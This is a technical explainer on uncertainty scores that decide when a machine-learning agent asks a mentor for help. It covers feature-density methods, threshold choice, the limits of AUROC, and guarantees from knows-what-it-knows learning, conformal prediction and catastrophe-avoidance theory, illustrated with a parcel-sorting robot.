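# What guarantees about asking for help require of an uncertainty score

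## Agents that ask for help when an input looks unfamiliar

An agent that asks for help is a machine-learning system that makes most decisions itself and hands the rest to a mentor, a trusted person or program that chooses the action instead. Robots, game-playing programs and image classifiers can work this way. Trained systems often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, and an accident is usually worse than spending a minute of a mentor's time to prevent it. The main difficulty is deciding when to ask. Many agents compute a number that is meant to be high for unfamiliar inputs, and ask for help when it exceeds a threshold.

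Many of these uncertainty scores are heuristics. They work on the cases people have tried, but nobody has proved how often an agent that relies on them will ask for help or make a mistake. Such proofs exist in three bodies of theory (knows-what-it-knows learning, Bayesian agents with a mentor, and conformal prediction), but each proof depends on properties that a heuristic may lack. One popular heuristic, feature density, measures how densely the training data lie around an input after a neural network has processed both.

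### The trigger

Write $x$ for the current input, $s(x)$ for its score and $\tau$ for the threshold. The trigger is then the rule

$$\text{ask if } s(x) > \tau, \text{ otherwise act.}$$

A request is a single instance of the agent asking for help. A novelty score is any $s$ meant to be high for inputs unlike the training data, though the name doesn't imply any guarantee.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement in CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When it was later moved to random places, the agent kept running right, past the coin. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved. The scores tested were several measures of how undecided the agent was between actions, and an anomaly detector applied to either the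 raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. Over 1,000 levels, the agent did better with every score than when it never asked for help. It also did better when it asked at random, which beat the action-based scores and roughly matched the anomaly detector. With the action-based scores, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. A competent mentor improves results even when the timing is arbitrary, so beating an agent that never asks is weak evidence that a score detects unfamiliar inputs.

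Suppose a robot at a conveyor belt sorts one parcel per step. The input $x$ is a camera image, the action is a choice of chute, and the mentor is an operator who can choose the chute remotely. Padded envelopes with a lithium-battery mark belong in a chute of their own. They turn up at random about once in 1,000 steps, so over a million steps the robot meets about 1,000 battery envelopes and 999,000 ordinary parcels. A training log of 1,000 parcels would contain no battery envelope with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. Assume the robot was trained on such a log. A battery envelope in the wrong chute is a hazard. A needless request wastes the operator's time, which matters more when one person supervises a fleet of robots.

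The robot's choice can be uncertain because it has never seen a battery envelope. This is epistemic uncertainty, and examples of battery envelopes would remove it. The choice can also be uncertain because rain has smeared an address so that two readings are equally plausible. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and more smeared labels would not settle which reading is right. Feature density is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty.

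### What a network's features are

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the network without that layer as a feature extractor $f$. The list of numbers it produces for an input $x$, $z = f(x)$, is the input's feature representation.

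Training arranges these lists so that a simple last layer can tell the classes apart. It tends to put parcels bound for the same chute close together and to shrink differences that don't affect the choice of chute. This makes distance between features more useful than distance between pixels, since two photographs of the same parcel, taken from positions an inch apart, can differ in nearly every pixel.

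The drawback is that nothing in training makes the network keep information the task does not need. In CoinRun, the coin's position had never mattered during training, and Trinh and colleagues found signs that the agent's features left the coin out. To see how well asking could work, they trained two request policies directly on the moved-coin levels, which no real deployment would allow. The policy given the raw image asked for help on 11.4 percent of steps with the coin in view and never otherwise. The policy given only the agent's features asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin in view and 13.4 percent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges instead. A battery mark on an envelope is also a small patch of pixels, and a network trained without such envelopes may discard it. This would be an instance of feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same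 representation.

### Two scores computed from features

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU, comes from Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They train an ordinary classifier, with some constraints on its layers to discourage feature collapse, and then run the training set through it once more. For each class $c$ they compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the features, their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, and the share $\pi_c$ of training examples that belong to the class. Those numbers define one Gaussian, or bell-shaped cloud, per class. The density at a feature vector $z$ is the weighted sum of the clouds, and the score is its negative logarithm:

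$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c), \qquad s_{\text{DDU}}(x) = -\log q(f(x)).$$

For a single class the formula reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi\Sigma_c),$$

which is half a squared distance from the class mean plus a constant. The distance is in units of the class's own spread. If parcels for one chute vary a lot along one feature and hardly at all along another, a small departure along the steady feature raises the score more.

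Low density should mean that an input is unfamiliar, but it is easy to reverse this by mistake. Mukhoti and colleagues state it correctly in their text, yet their pseudo-code flags an input when its log density is *above* the threshold. Valdenegro-Toro makes the same reversal in one sentence. An agent built from either passage as written would ask for help with its most familiar inputs and act alone on the unfamiliar ones.

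The size of a DDU score also means nothing on its own. Multiplying all $d$ features by a constant $\lambda$ and refitting the Gaussians shifts every score by $d \log \lambda$ without changing the order of the inputs. A threshold that suits one network therefore doesn't indicate what threshold would suit another.

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, or DUQ, is slightly older. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replace the classifier's last layer with a comparison between the input's features and one centroid $e_c$ per class. The centroid is a running average of the features of that class's examples, after a learned matrix $W_c$ has mapped them to $n$ numbers. Closeness is a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 away from it:

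$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad s_{\text{DUQ}}(x) = 1 - \max_c K_c(x).$$

The network predicts the class with the largest kernel value. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes the score as 1 minus that value, so a higher score means a less familiar input. The length scale $\sigma$ sets how fast the kernel value decays with distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, which worked best in the original image experiments, an average squared deviation of 0.01 per coordinate gives a score of 0.39, and one of 0.1 gives 0.993. DUQ does not fit a probability density, but it belongs with DDU here because its score also depends only on where the features lie relative to those of the training classes.

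A DUQ score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of error. It could be read that way if the scores were calibrated, meaning that errors occurred in 90 percent of the cases scored 0.9, and likewise for other scores. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list a calibrated version of DUQ as future work.

### Where the threshold comes from

The usual way to set the cut-off is to take a percentile of the scores on familiar data. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest the 99 percent quantile of the training set. (Taken literally, this would flag the 99 percent of training points whose density is below that quantile, so they presumably mean the 99th percentile of the negative log density.) Familiar data held out from fitting is safer, because the Gaussians fit their own training points most closely and new ordinary parcels will tend to score somewhat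 higher. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses held-out expert demonstrations to set the cut-offs for two-armed robots, which pass control to a human operator only after several consecutive evaluations fall on the wrong side.

A percentile fixes how often ordinary inputs cause requests. At the 99th percentile, the parcel robot would ask about roughly 9,990 of its 999,000 ordinary parcels, provided they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The percentile does not control how many battery envelopes score below it. *ASAT* (2025) criticizes the common practice of setting thresholds from familiar data alone because it leaves the rate of missed novel inputs uncontrolled. In the CoinRun experiment, percentiles of the action-based scores from the original levels gave almost exactly the matching request rates on the altered ones, so that a 20th-percentile cut-off produced requests on about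 20 percent of steps. This match could mean that moving the coin barely changed the scores, even though it looks like good control of the request rate.

Other designs set the threshold according to how often the mentor is willing to help. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the mentor chooses a budget $\alpha$, the desired share of steps with a request, and the algorithm sets the novelty threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile over the states the robot has already visited. The robot then asks for help at roughly rate $\alpha$ on similar states, whether or not any of them is truly new. Hoque and colleagues also argue that novelty is not enough, because some familiar tasks, such as setting an object on a crowded shelf, demand precision the robot may lack. They add an estimate of the risk of failure with its own $(1-\alpha)$ quantile threshold, and the robot asks if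 either score exceeds its threshold. The combined rate can then reach $2\alpha$ on the states used to set the thresholds.

Engineers who have examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs can choose the threshold that gives a desired rate of false alarms or misses. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) lists this option alongside the percentile. For the parcel robot, engineers would need either battery envelopes, in which case it might be simpler to train on them, or stand-ins whose scores happen to fall in the same range. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a third image dataset to choose one of DUQ's settings, and warned that a suitable dataset is hard to find when the concern is something like a scan that shows a new disease.

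Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, simulate the deployment instead, with a deliberately under-trained copy of the agent as the agent and the fully trained one as the mentor. They keep whichever request policy gets the most reward after subtracting a penalty for each step the mentor takes. They compared 23 ways of proposing policies across 19 environments, and no method was consistently best.

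### Why separating two datasets does not settle how often an agent asks or errs

Most published evidence for novelty scores takes another form. Researchers train a network on one image dataset, score its test images along with images from a different dataset, and report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

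The definition contains no threshold, but an agent needs one to run. DDU reaches an AUROC of about 0.98 when it separates photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. Robots with that same AUROC can behave very differently. The table gives four cases for a million parcels, 1,000 of which are battery envelopes.

| How the scores lie (AUROC 0.98 in every row) | Threshold | Requests about ordinary parcels | Battery envelopes missed |
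|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves of equal width | 99th percentile of ordinary scores | 9,990 | about 280 |
| Two bell curves of equal width | Low enough to catch 95% of envelopes | about 104,000 | 50 |
| 2% of envelopes score below every ordinary parcel, the rest above | Just above the highest ordinary score | 0 | 20 |
| 2% of ordinary parcels score above every envelope, the rest below | Just below the lowest envelope score | 19,980 | 0 |

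At ten seconds a request, the second row would cost an operator about 290 hours.

The problem gets worse when novel inputs are rare, but AUROC doesn't reflect this because it is the same whether they are half the stream or a thousandth of it. For this reason, *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when novel inputs are rare. In the first row of the table, where the robot catches about 720 envelopes, only one request in 15 concerns an envelope. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audited detectors of unusual events in surveillance video at the threshold that catches 90 percent of anomalous frames. Even on the dataset that each detector was fitted to, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames.

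Many benchmarks also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of novel inputs. This is closer to what an operator needs, and it can reverse a ranking based on AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for reinforcement-learning agents under nine kinds of disturbance, and for one kind, the detector with the lower false-alarm rate also has the lower AUROC. But setting this threshold requires novel inputs, and the parcel robot's engineers have none.

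The choice of novel dataset also matters. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors on known outliers, then tested them on new images from the same outlier datasets and on an outlier dataset left out of the fitting. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a linear detector on the features had an AUROC of 94.5 percent on the outlier datasets used in fitting and 74.7 percent on those left out. A reference score that used no outliers reached 80.8 percent. Much of what the detector had learned was specific to the outliers it was fitted on. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation dataset did generalize. However, that constant is part of the score, and Lee and Kang evaluated it by AUROC, so their result does not show that a threshold set on one dataset will work on another.

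An input can be novel without causing an error. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a toy problem with two features, both usually within a few units of zero, in which the correct label depends only on the sign of the first. The point (1, 1000) is very novel, but a classifier that ignores the second feature still labels it correctly. An alarm would be useful if the second feature were a medical measurement but not if it were the temperature on a distant planet, and the training data don't show which case applies. Classifiers can also make errors on familiar-looking inputs, which a novelty score is not designed to find. In a test closer to deployment, van Amersfoort and colleagues pooled familiar and novel test images, discarded the highest-scoring ones and measured accuracy on the rest. This test counts errors, but only for a particular mixture of images. In one of their two pools about 72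 percent of the images were novel, compared with 0.1 percent on the conveyor belt.

All these tests score a frozen network once, but the parcel robot runs for a million steps, and its operator answers every request. If the robot never learns from the answers, it will keep asking about battery envelopes as long as they score above $\tau$, up to 1,000 times. If it adds each answer to its training data and refits the density, the envelopes' scores should fall and the requests should stop. This may take only a handful of examples, and it may happen before the robot has learned the right chute.

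## Choosing what the guarantee should promise

A robot that stops asking before it has learned the right chute makes few requests and many mistakes. If its threshold is low enough, it asks about every parcel and makes no mistakes of its own, but the operator sorts a million parcels by hand. An agent can therefore meet a limit on harm alone by always asking, and a limit on requests alone by never asking. A useful guarantee limits both harm and requests for the same agent with the same threshold.

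One could assign a penalty to each request, add the penalties for mistakes and limit the total. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead limits mistakes and requests separately, because it is unclear how large the penalty for a request should be. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) also uses separate limits and works out how they trade off. Its learner has a setting $a$ between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner makes at most about $T^a$ mistakes. It also makes at most about $T^{1-a}$ more requests than the rule that asks least often among those in a given class that never err. Ignoring constants, $a = 1/2$ gives 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra requests in a million steps, while $a = 1/3$ gives 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra requests. No learner can guarantee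 exponents that add up to less than 1.

### What counts as harm

If a misrouted parcel only has to be fetched back, a limit on errors per step is reasonable. The limit can be a frequency, such as one wrong parcel in 100, or it can apply to every answer. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) defines knows-what-it-knows learning by the second, stricter form: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every answer the agent gives over the whole run must be within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the truth. A choice of chute is either right or wrong, so for the parcel robot this means making no mistakes.

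If the agent knows only that one of a million candidate rules is correct, the basic method may need 999,999 requests for help. A variant that is allowed to make one mistake needs at most 2,000, but it must also see the right answer on steps when it did not ask.

Errors per step are the wrong measure if a single mistake can burn down the warehouse. A one-in-a-million chance of fire at each step adds up to about a 63 percent chance over a million steps. A fire can remain likely even if the average risk per step falls to zero as runs get longer. For example, if the chance of fire at each step of a $T$-step run is $1/\sqrt{T}$, the chance of finishing without a fire is about $e^{-\sqrt{T}}$, which is effectively zero for a million steps.

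Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore limit the total. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, and $p_t^m$ the same chance if it took the mentor's action. They want the expected value of

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t^m - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

to approach zero as $T$ grows. Risk still accumulates within a run. The agent knows $T$ in advance and is more cautious when it has a longer run ahead.

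The difference above also measures performance relative to the mentor. If the operator would have a 5 percent chance of causing a fire over the run, a difference of 0.01 allows the robot a 6 percent chance. If the operator is almost certain to cause one, the promise is worthless, since the robot can hardly do worse.

Other guarantees allow the agent to outperform its mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) guarantees performance close to the best possible, provided the mentor never makes an irreparable mistake and has some small chance of choosing the best action. Such a mentor might otherwise pick among safe actions at random, so an agent that always asked would be safe but could perform badly.

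### How many requests

The strongest limit on requests for help is a fixed maximum for the whole run, however long it lasts. Knows-what-it-knows learning guarantees this, so the operator is eventually no longer needed.

A vanishing rate is a weaker guarantee, because the total number of requests may keep growing as long as their share of steps approaches zero. That share can fall slowly. If the total after $T$ steps grows as $T^{0.9}$, the rate vanishes, but there are still about 251,000 requests in the first million steps.

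A fixed rate of requests is an even weaker guarantee, which a percentile threshold provides on familiar data. It can still be the right choice. If rain keeps smearing addresses and only the operator can find out where those parcels should go, a robot that must not misroute them will always need to ask. Gangrade and colleagues allow for this by counting only the requests beyond those made by the best error-free rule, which may itself keep asking forever. Knows-what-it-knows learning usually treats requests as temporary, ending once the agent has learned what it needs.

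### Which inputs, and whether the promise holds for each

A guarantee against an adversary holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen in response to everything the agent has done. This matters even when nobody is malicious, because the agent's own actions can affect its inputs. For example, a parcel the robot misroutes can jam a chute and change what arrives next.

A milder assumption is that inputs come from a spread-out distribution. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues fix a baseline distribution $\beta$ and require that the next input fall in any region $A$ with probability at most $\beta(A)/\sigma$, for some $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a region that holds a millionth of the baseline probability has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the next input. The input distribution may change from step to step, but it can't keep concentrating on one awkward input.

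Conformal prediction usually assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. The assumption is plausible if battery envelopes turn up at random both in the calibration log and afterwards. It fails if a customer starts posting batteries the week after the log ends.

The promise may also hold only on average. Suppose a robot sorts every ordinary parcel correctly and every battery envelope wrongly. If one parcel in a thousand is a battery envelope, the robot keeps a promise of 99.9 percent accuracy while failing on every parcel the promise was meant to protect. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) warns that in high-stakes decisions, a correct average can hide large differences between subgroups. A promise for each input would prevent this, but *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that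 conformal methods can't deliver one without degenerate prediction sets.

### Calibration, coverage and shrinking with data

Sellers of an uncertainty score may say that it is calibrated, has coverage, or falls as the agent learns, which are different properties.

Let $W$ be 1 if the agent's own choice would be wrong and 0 if it would be right. A score $s$ between 0 and 1 is *calibrated* if, for every value $v$ that it takes,

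$$P(W = 1 \mid s(X) = v) = v.$$

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the same condition for predictions of any yes-or-no outcome.

*Coverage* is a property of sets of answers. Let $Y$ be the right answer and $C(X)$ the set that the agent reports as possible. The sets have coverage at level $1-\alpha$ if

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) calls this marginal coverage, because it averages over inputs.

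A score *shrinks with data* if enough labelled examples near an input bring that input's score as close to zero as one likes. More exactly, for every input $x$ and every $\eta > 0$ there are a distance $r > 0$ and a number $m$ such that $s(x) \le \eta$ whenever the agent has at least $m$ labelled examples within $r$ of $x$.

None of these properties implies another. Suppose a smeared label turns up repeatedly and always looks the same. Chute 4 is right in 80 percent of cases and chute 7 in the other 20 percent, and nothing in the image shows which. Three robots guess chute 4, and $k$ is the number of labelled examples they have seen. The coverage target is 90 percent.

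| Robot | Score | Reported set | Calibrated? | 90% coverage? | Shrinks with data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Chute 4 | Yes | No, 80% | No |
| B | 0.5 | Chutes 4 and 7 | No, it errs in 20% of cases | Yes, 100% | No |
| C | $1/(k+1)$ | Chute 4 | No, at $k = 99$ the score is 0.01 and it errs in 20% of cases | No, 80% | Yes |

Robot A could reach its coverage target by adding chute 7 to its set. In general, an agent can build covering sets by adding answers until their stated probabilities total 90 percent, but this requires calibrated probabilities for all the answers. A calibrated probability that the first guess is wrong isn't enough when there are more than two chutes.

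Suppose each robot asks for help when its score exceeds 0.1. Robots A and B ask about the smeared label every time. Robot C asks nine times and then sends every later parcel with that label to chute 4, so it misroutes one in five of them. A score that shrinks with data limits requests, because it eventually stays below the threshold. A calibrated score limits errors. If an agent acts only when such a score is at most $\tau$, at most a fraction $\tau$ of those actions are wrong, on average over inputs. No score can have both properties for this label, because the chance of error stays at 20 percent however much data the robot collects.

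Coverage has the same difficulty with noise. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) considers two labels that are equally likely at every input. To get 90 percent coverage, an agent must report both labels for at least 80 percent of inputs, even with unlimited data. A procedure can also achieve coverage without looking at the input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes one that reports all possible answers with probability $1-\alpha$ and none otherwise. It has the promised coverage at every input, but its output carries no information about the correct answer.

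Calibration can be just as useless for deciding when to ask for help. If a robot that never learns sorts all 999,000 ordinary parcels correctly and misroutes all 1,000 battery envelopes, a constant score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, since one parcel in 1,000 goes wrong. But whatever the threshold, the robot will ask about every parcel or none. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* makes the same point about a predictor that ignores its observation.

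What the constant score lacks is sharpness, the extent to which the score separates cases with different chances of error. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) splits a predictor's mean squared error into parts, which for an error score are

$$\mathbb{E}[(W-s)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(W) - \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(P(W=1 \mid s))}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s - P(W=1 \mid s))^2]}_{\text{lack of calibration}}.$$

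For this robot, $\operatorname{Var}(W)$ is 0.000999. The constant score has no sharpness, so its squared error is also 0.000999. A score of 1 for envelopes and 0 for everything else has the greatest possible sharpness and a squared error of zero. Both are perfectly calibrated. A score of 0.6 for envelopes and 0.5 for other parcels also separates the two kinds of parcel perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but is badly calibrated.

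### Heaven or Hell

When mistakes are irreversible, a guarantee needs assumptions whatever it promises. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with their "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which.

Kosoy makes the argument with two worlds that are identical except that the actions have swapped roles. Suppose the agent takes the left action with probability $q$. It ends up in Hell with probability $q$ in one world and $1-q$ in the other, so in at least one world this probability is 1/2 or more. If each later step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the agent's expected loss in that world is at least $(T-1)/2$, or about half the maximum reward. Learning can't help, because the agent gets its first evidence after the decision. A novelty score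 might flag the choice as unfamiliar, but it would not show which action leads to Hell.

Many theorems about learning avoid the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any mistake, or that someone periodically resets them. Others assume the agent knows enough in advance to avoid disaster. Some use a definition of success that ignores the damage already done. Under asymptotic optimality, for instance, an agent only has to end up doing as well as possible from its current position, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad meets the standard.

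Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that that standard gives little protection. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must keep trying everything. With probability 1, it either gets destroyed or becomes so incapacitated that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

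An agent can solve the original problem with one request to a mentor who knows the way to Heaven. But if every step brings a new, unrelated choice of this kind, the agent has to ask every time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in the worst case, an agent whose request rate falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. To ask less often, the agent needs an assumption that lets it apply one answer to other cases. The frameworks below differ in both their assumptions and their guarantees.

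| Framework | Limit on harm | Limit on requests | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows-what-it-knows learning | Every answer within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole run | A fixed number | Chosen by an adversary |
| Online selective classification (finite class of rules) | About $T^a$ mistakes | About $T^{1-a}$ more than the best error-free rule | Chosen by an adversary |
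| Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor | Total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's or better | Vanishing rate | Adversarial or spread-out, depending on the class of mentor policies |
| Learning under irreversible dynamics | Average reward approaches the mentor's or better | Vanishing rate | Affected by the agent's own actions |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Average reward approaches the best possible | Vanishing rate | Affected by the agent's own actions |
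| Pessimistic Bayesian agent | In the long run, at least the mentor's performance; with high probability, the agent never causes a given kind of event for the first time | Probability of asking approaches zero | Affected by the whole history, including the agent's actions |
| Conformal prediction | Right answer in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, on average over inputs | None from coverage alone | Exchangeable with the calibration cases |

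## Knows-what-it-knows learning: accurate answers and a bounded number of requests

Knows-what-it-knows learning, or KWIK, grew out of reinforcement learning, where an agent's own choices determine which data it sees. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) motivates it with a navigation problem in which an agent repeatedly crosses a network of paths. Each edge has a known list of three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. On its first trip, the agent takes the shortest route and finds that an edge with the list (1, 1, 1) has a cost of 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) has a cost of 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) fit both observations. An agent that adopts them will take the same route forever, because they give every other route a higher predicted cost, even though one of those routes has a lower actual cost.

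A more careful agent works out which costs it can deduce from its data. An edge with the list (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because its list is the difference between the two lists the agent has observed. No combination of those two lists gives (0, 0, 1), so an edge with that list could have any cost. The agent tries a route that contains such an edge, finds that the edge costs 0, and can then compute every other cost. With $d$ numbers per edge, this kind of agent takes a suboptimal route at most $d$ times.

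### The protocol

KWIK turns this into a general set of requirements. Let $H$ be a set of candidate functions, which must contain the true function $h^*$ (realizability). A run goes as follows.

1. The agent and the environment both know $H$, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The environment picks $h^*$ from $H$.
2. At each step the environment picks an input $x$, possibly in response to everything the agent has done so far.
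3. The agent either gives an answer $\hat y$ or makes a request.
4. If it answers, $\hat y$ must lie within $\varepsilon$ of $h^*(x)$. A single answer outside that range makes the whole run a failure. The agent gets no feedback on its answers.
5. If it makes a request, it sees $h^*(x)$ or a noisy observation that equals $h^*(x)$ on average.

The probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$, and the number of requests must stay within a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$ however long the run lasts.

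The older mistake-bound model also lets an adversary choose the inputs, but the agent has to answer every time and gets a correction after each mistake. Any KWIK agent can become a mistake-bound agent by guessing wherever it would have asked, and it then makes at most $B$ mistakes. Converting a mistake-bound agent into a KWIK agent can require vastly more requests than the original agent made mistakes, because an agent that learns from its mistakes may not know beforehand when it will make one.

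When the observations are noisy, $h^*(x)$ is an average or a probability, and the guarantee covers only how accurately the learner estimates it. If parcels with the smeared label belong in chute 4 in 80 percent of cases, a robot that puts the probability at 0.8 is exactly right. If it then sends every such parcel to chute 4, it misroutes one in five and still meets the guarantee.

### Two learners that count

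The enumeration algorithm works when $H$ is finite and the mentor's answers contain no noise. The agent keeps a list of the candidates that agree with every answer so far. If they all give the same output for a new input, it answers with that output. Otherwise it makes a request and deletes the candidates that the mentor's answer contradicts. Each request removes at least one candidate, because the candidates disagreed, and the true function always stays on the list, so the agent makes at most $|H| - 1$ requests.

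Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has $n$ regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The agent doesn't know who these two are. There are $n(n-1)$ possible pairs, which is 380 for 20 customers, so the agent needs at most 379 requests to predict fights without error. If it instead memorized the outcome for each group of customers, it might need 1,048,576 requests.

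The coin learner deals with noise. Suppose some battery envelopes contain damaged cells and belong in a fireproof bin, and nothing in the image shows which. The robot has to estimate the share $p$ that belongs there. After $k$ independent answers from the operator, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share $\hat p$ is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

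Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives

$$k = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 184.4, so 185 requests are enough. Out of 1,000 envelopes, the robot asks about the first 185 and uses its estimate for the other 815. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 raises the number of requests to 738, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes 18,445, far more than the 1,000 envelopes in the stream.

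This learner fits the trigger directly, with a threshold of $\varepsilon$ and a score of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2k)}$, the error still possible after $k$ answers. The score depends on how many envelopes the operator has handled, not on the share of envelopes among all parcels.

A robot that handles $K$ kinds of input can run one such counter for each, using $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$ so that the failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. For 50 kinds, it makes at most 381 requests per kind, or 19,050 altogether. But the robot must be able to tell the kinds apart, and what it learns about one kind doesn't help with any other.

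### The width of a linear prediction

Linear regression does carry information from one input to another. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, assume that the right answer is $x^\top\theta^*$, where $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers with length at most 1 and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights with length at most $M$. Their agent keeps the matrix

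$$Q = \Big(I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over the inputs it has asked about. The score of a new input is its width $\lVert Qx\rVert$, and the agent makes a request when the width reaches a threshold $\alpha$. Each request adds to the sum, so the inverse gets smaller in the direction of that input. If the agent has asked $k$ times about the same input of length 1, its width is exactly $1/(k+1)$.

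A small width implies a small error. If $\eta_i$ is the noise in the $i$th observation, the error of the prediction is

$$\hat y - y = \sum_i (x^\top Q x_i)\,\eta_i \;-\; x^\top Q\theta^*.$$

The last term, which arises because the identity matrix in $Q$ pulls the estimate towards zero, is at most $M\lVert Qx\rVert$. The sum is a weighted combination of noise terms. The squares of its weights add up to at most $\lVert Qx\rVert$, so the sum's typical size is at most $\sqrt{\lVert Qx\rVert}$ times that of a single noise term. Because of the square root, the threshold has to shrink roughly as $\varepsilon^2$ to keep the error within $\varepsilon$.

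The limit on requests comes from the trace of $Q$, the sum of its diagonal entries. It starts at $n$ and can never become negative. A request at $x$ lowers it by

$$\frac{\lVert Qx\rVert^2}{1 + x^\top Qx} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\lVert Qx\rVert^2,$$

because $x^\top Qx$ is at most 1. The agent only asks when the width is at least $\alpha$, so every request uses up at least $\alpha^2/2$ of the trace. There can't be more than $2n/\alpha^2$ requests. With ten features and $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit is 2,000, although an environment that kept presenting one input would only cause ten. Nothing in the argument depends on how the environment picks its inputs, which is why the bound survives an adversary.

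With a threshold of order $\varepsilon^2$, the number of requests grows as $n/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on $M$. The earlier algorithm that Li and colleagues cite needed about $n^3/\varepsilon^4$ requests.

### Gaussian processes and general function classes

A Gaussian process replaces the linear assumption with a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the correlation expected between the function's values at two inputs, times their prior variance. After observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining variance at $x$ is

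$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x,$$

where $k_x$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the observed inputs, and $K$ holds the kernel values among those inputs. Linear regression is the special case $k(x,x') = x^\top x'$, for which $v(x) = x^\top Qx$ when $\sigma^2 = 1$. For a kernel with prior variance 1, $m$ observations at $x$ itself bring the variance down to $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + m)$. Far from all observations it stays near its prior value, so an agent that uses $v$ as its score asks about anything sufficiently unlike what it has asked about before.

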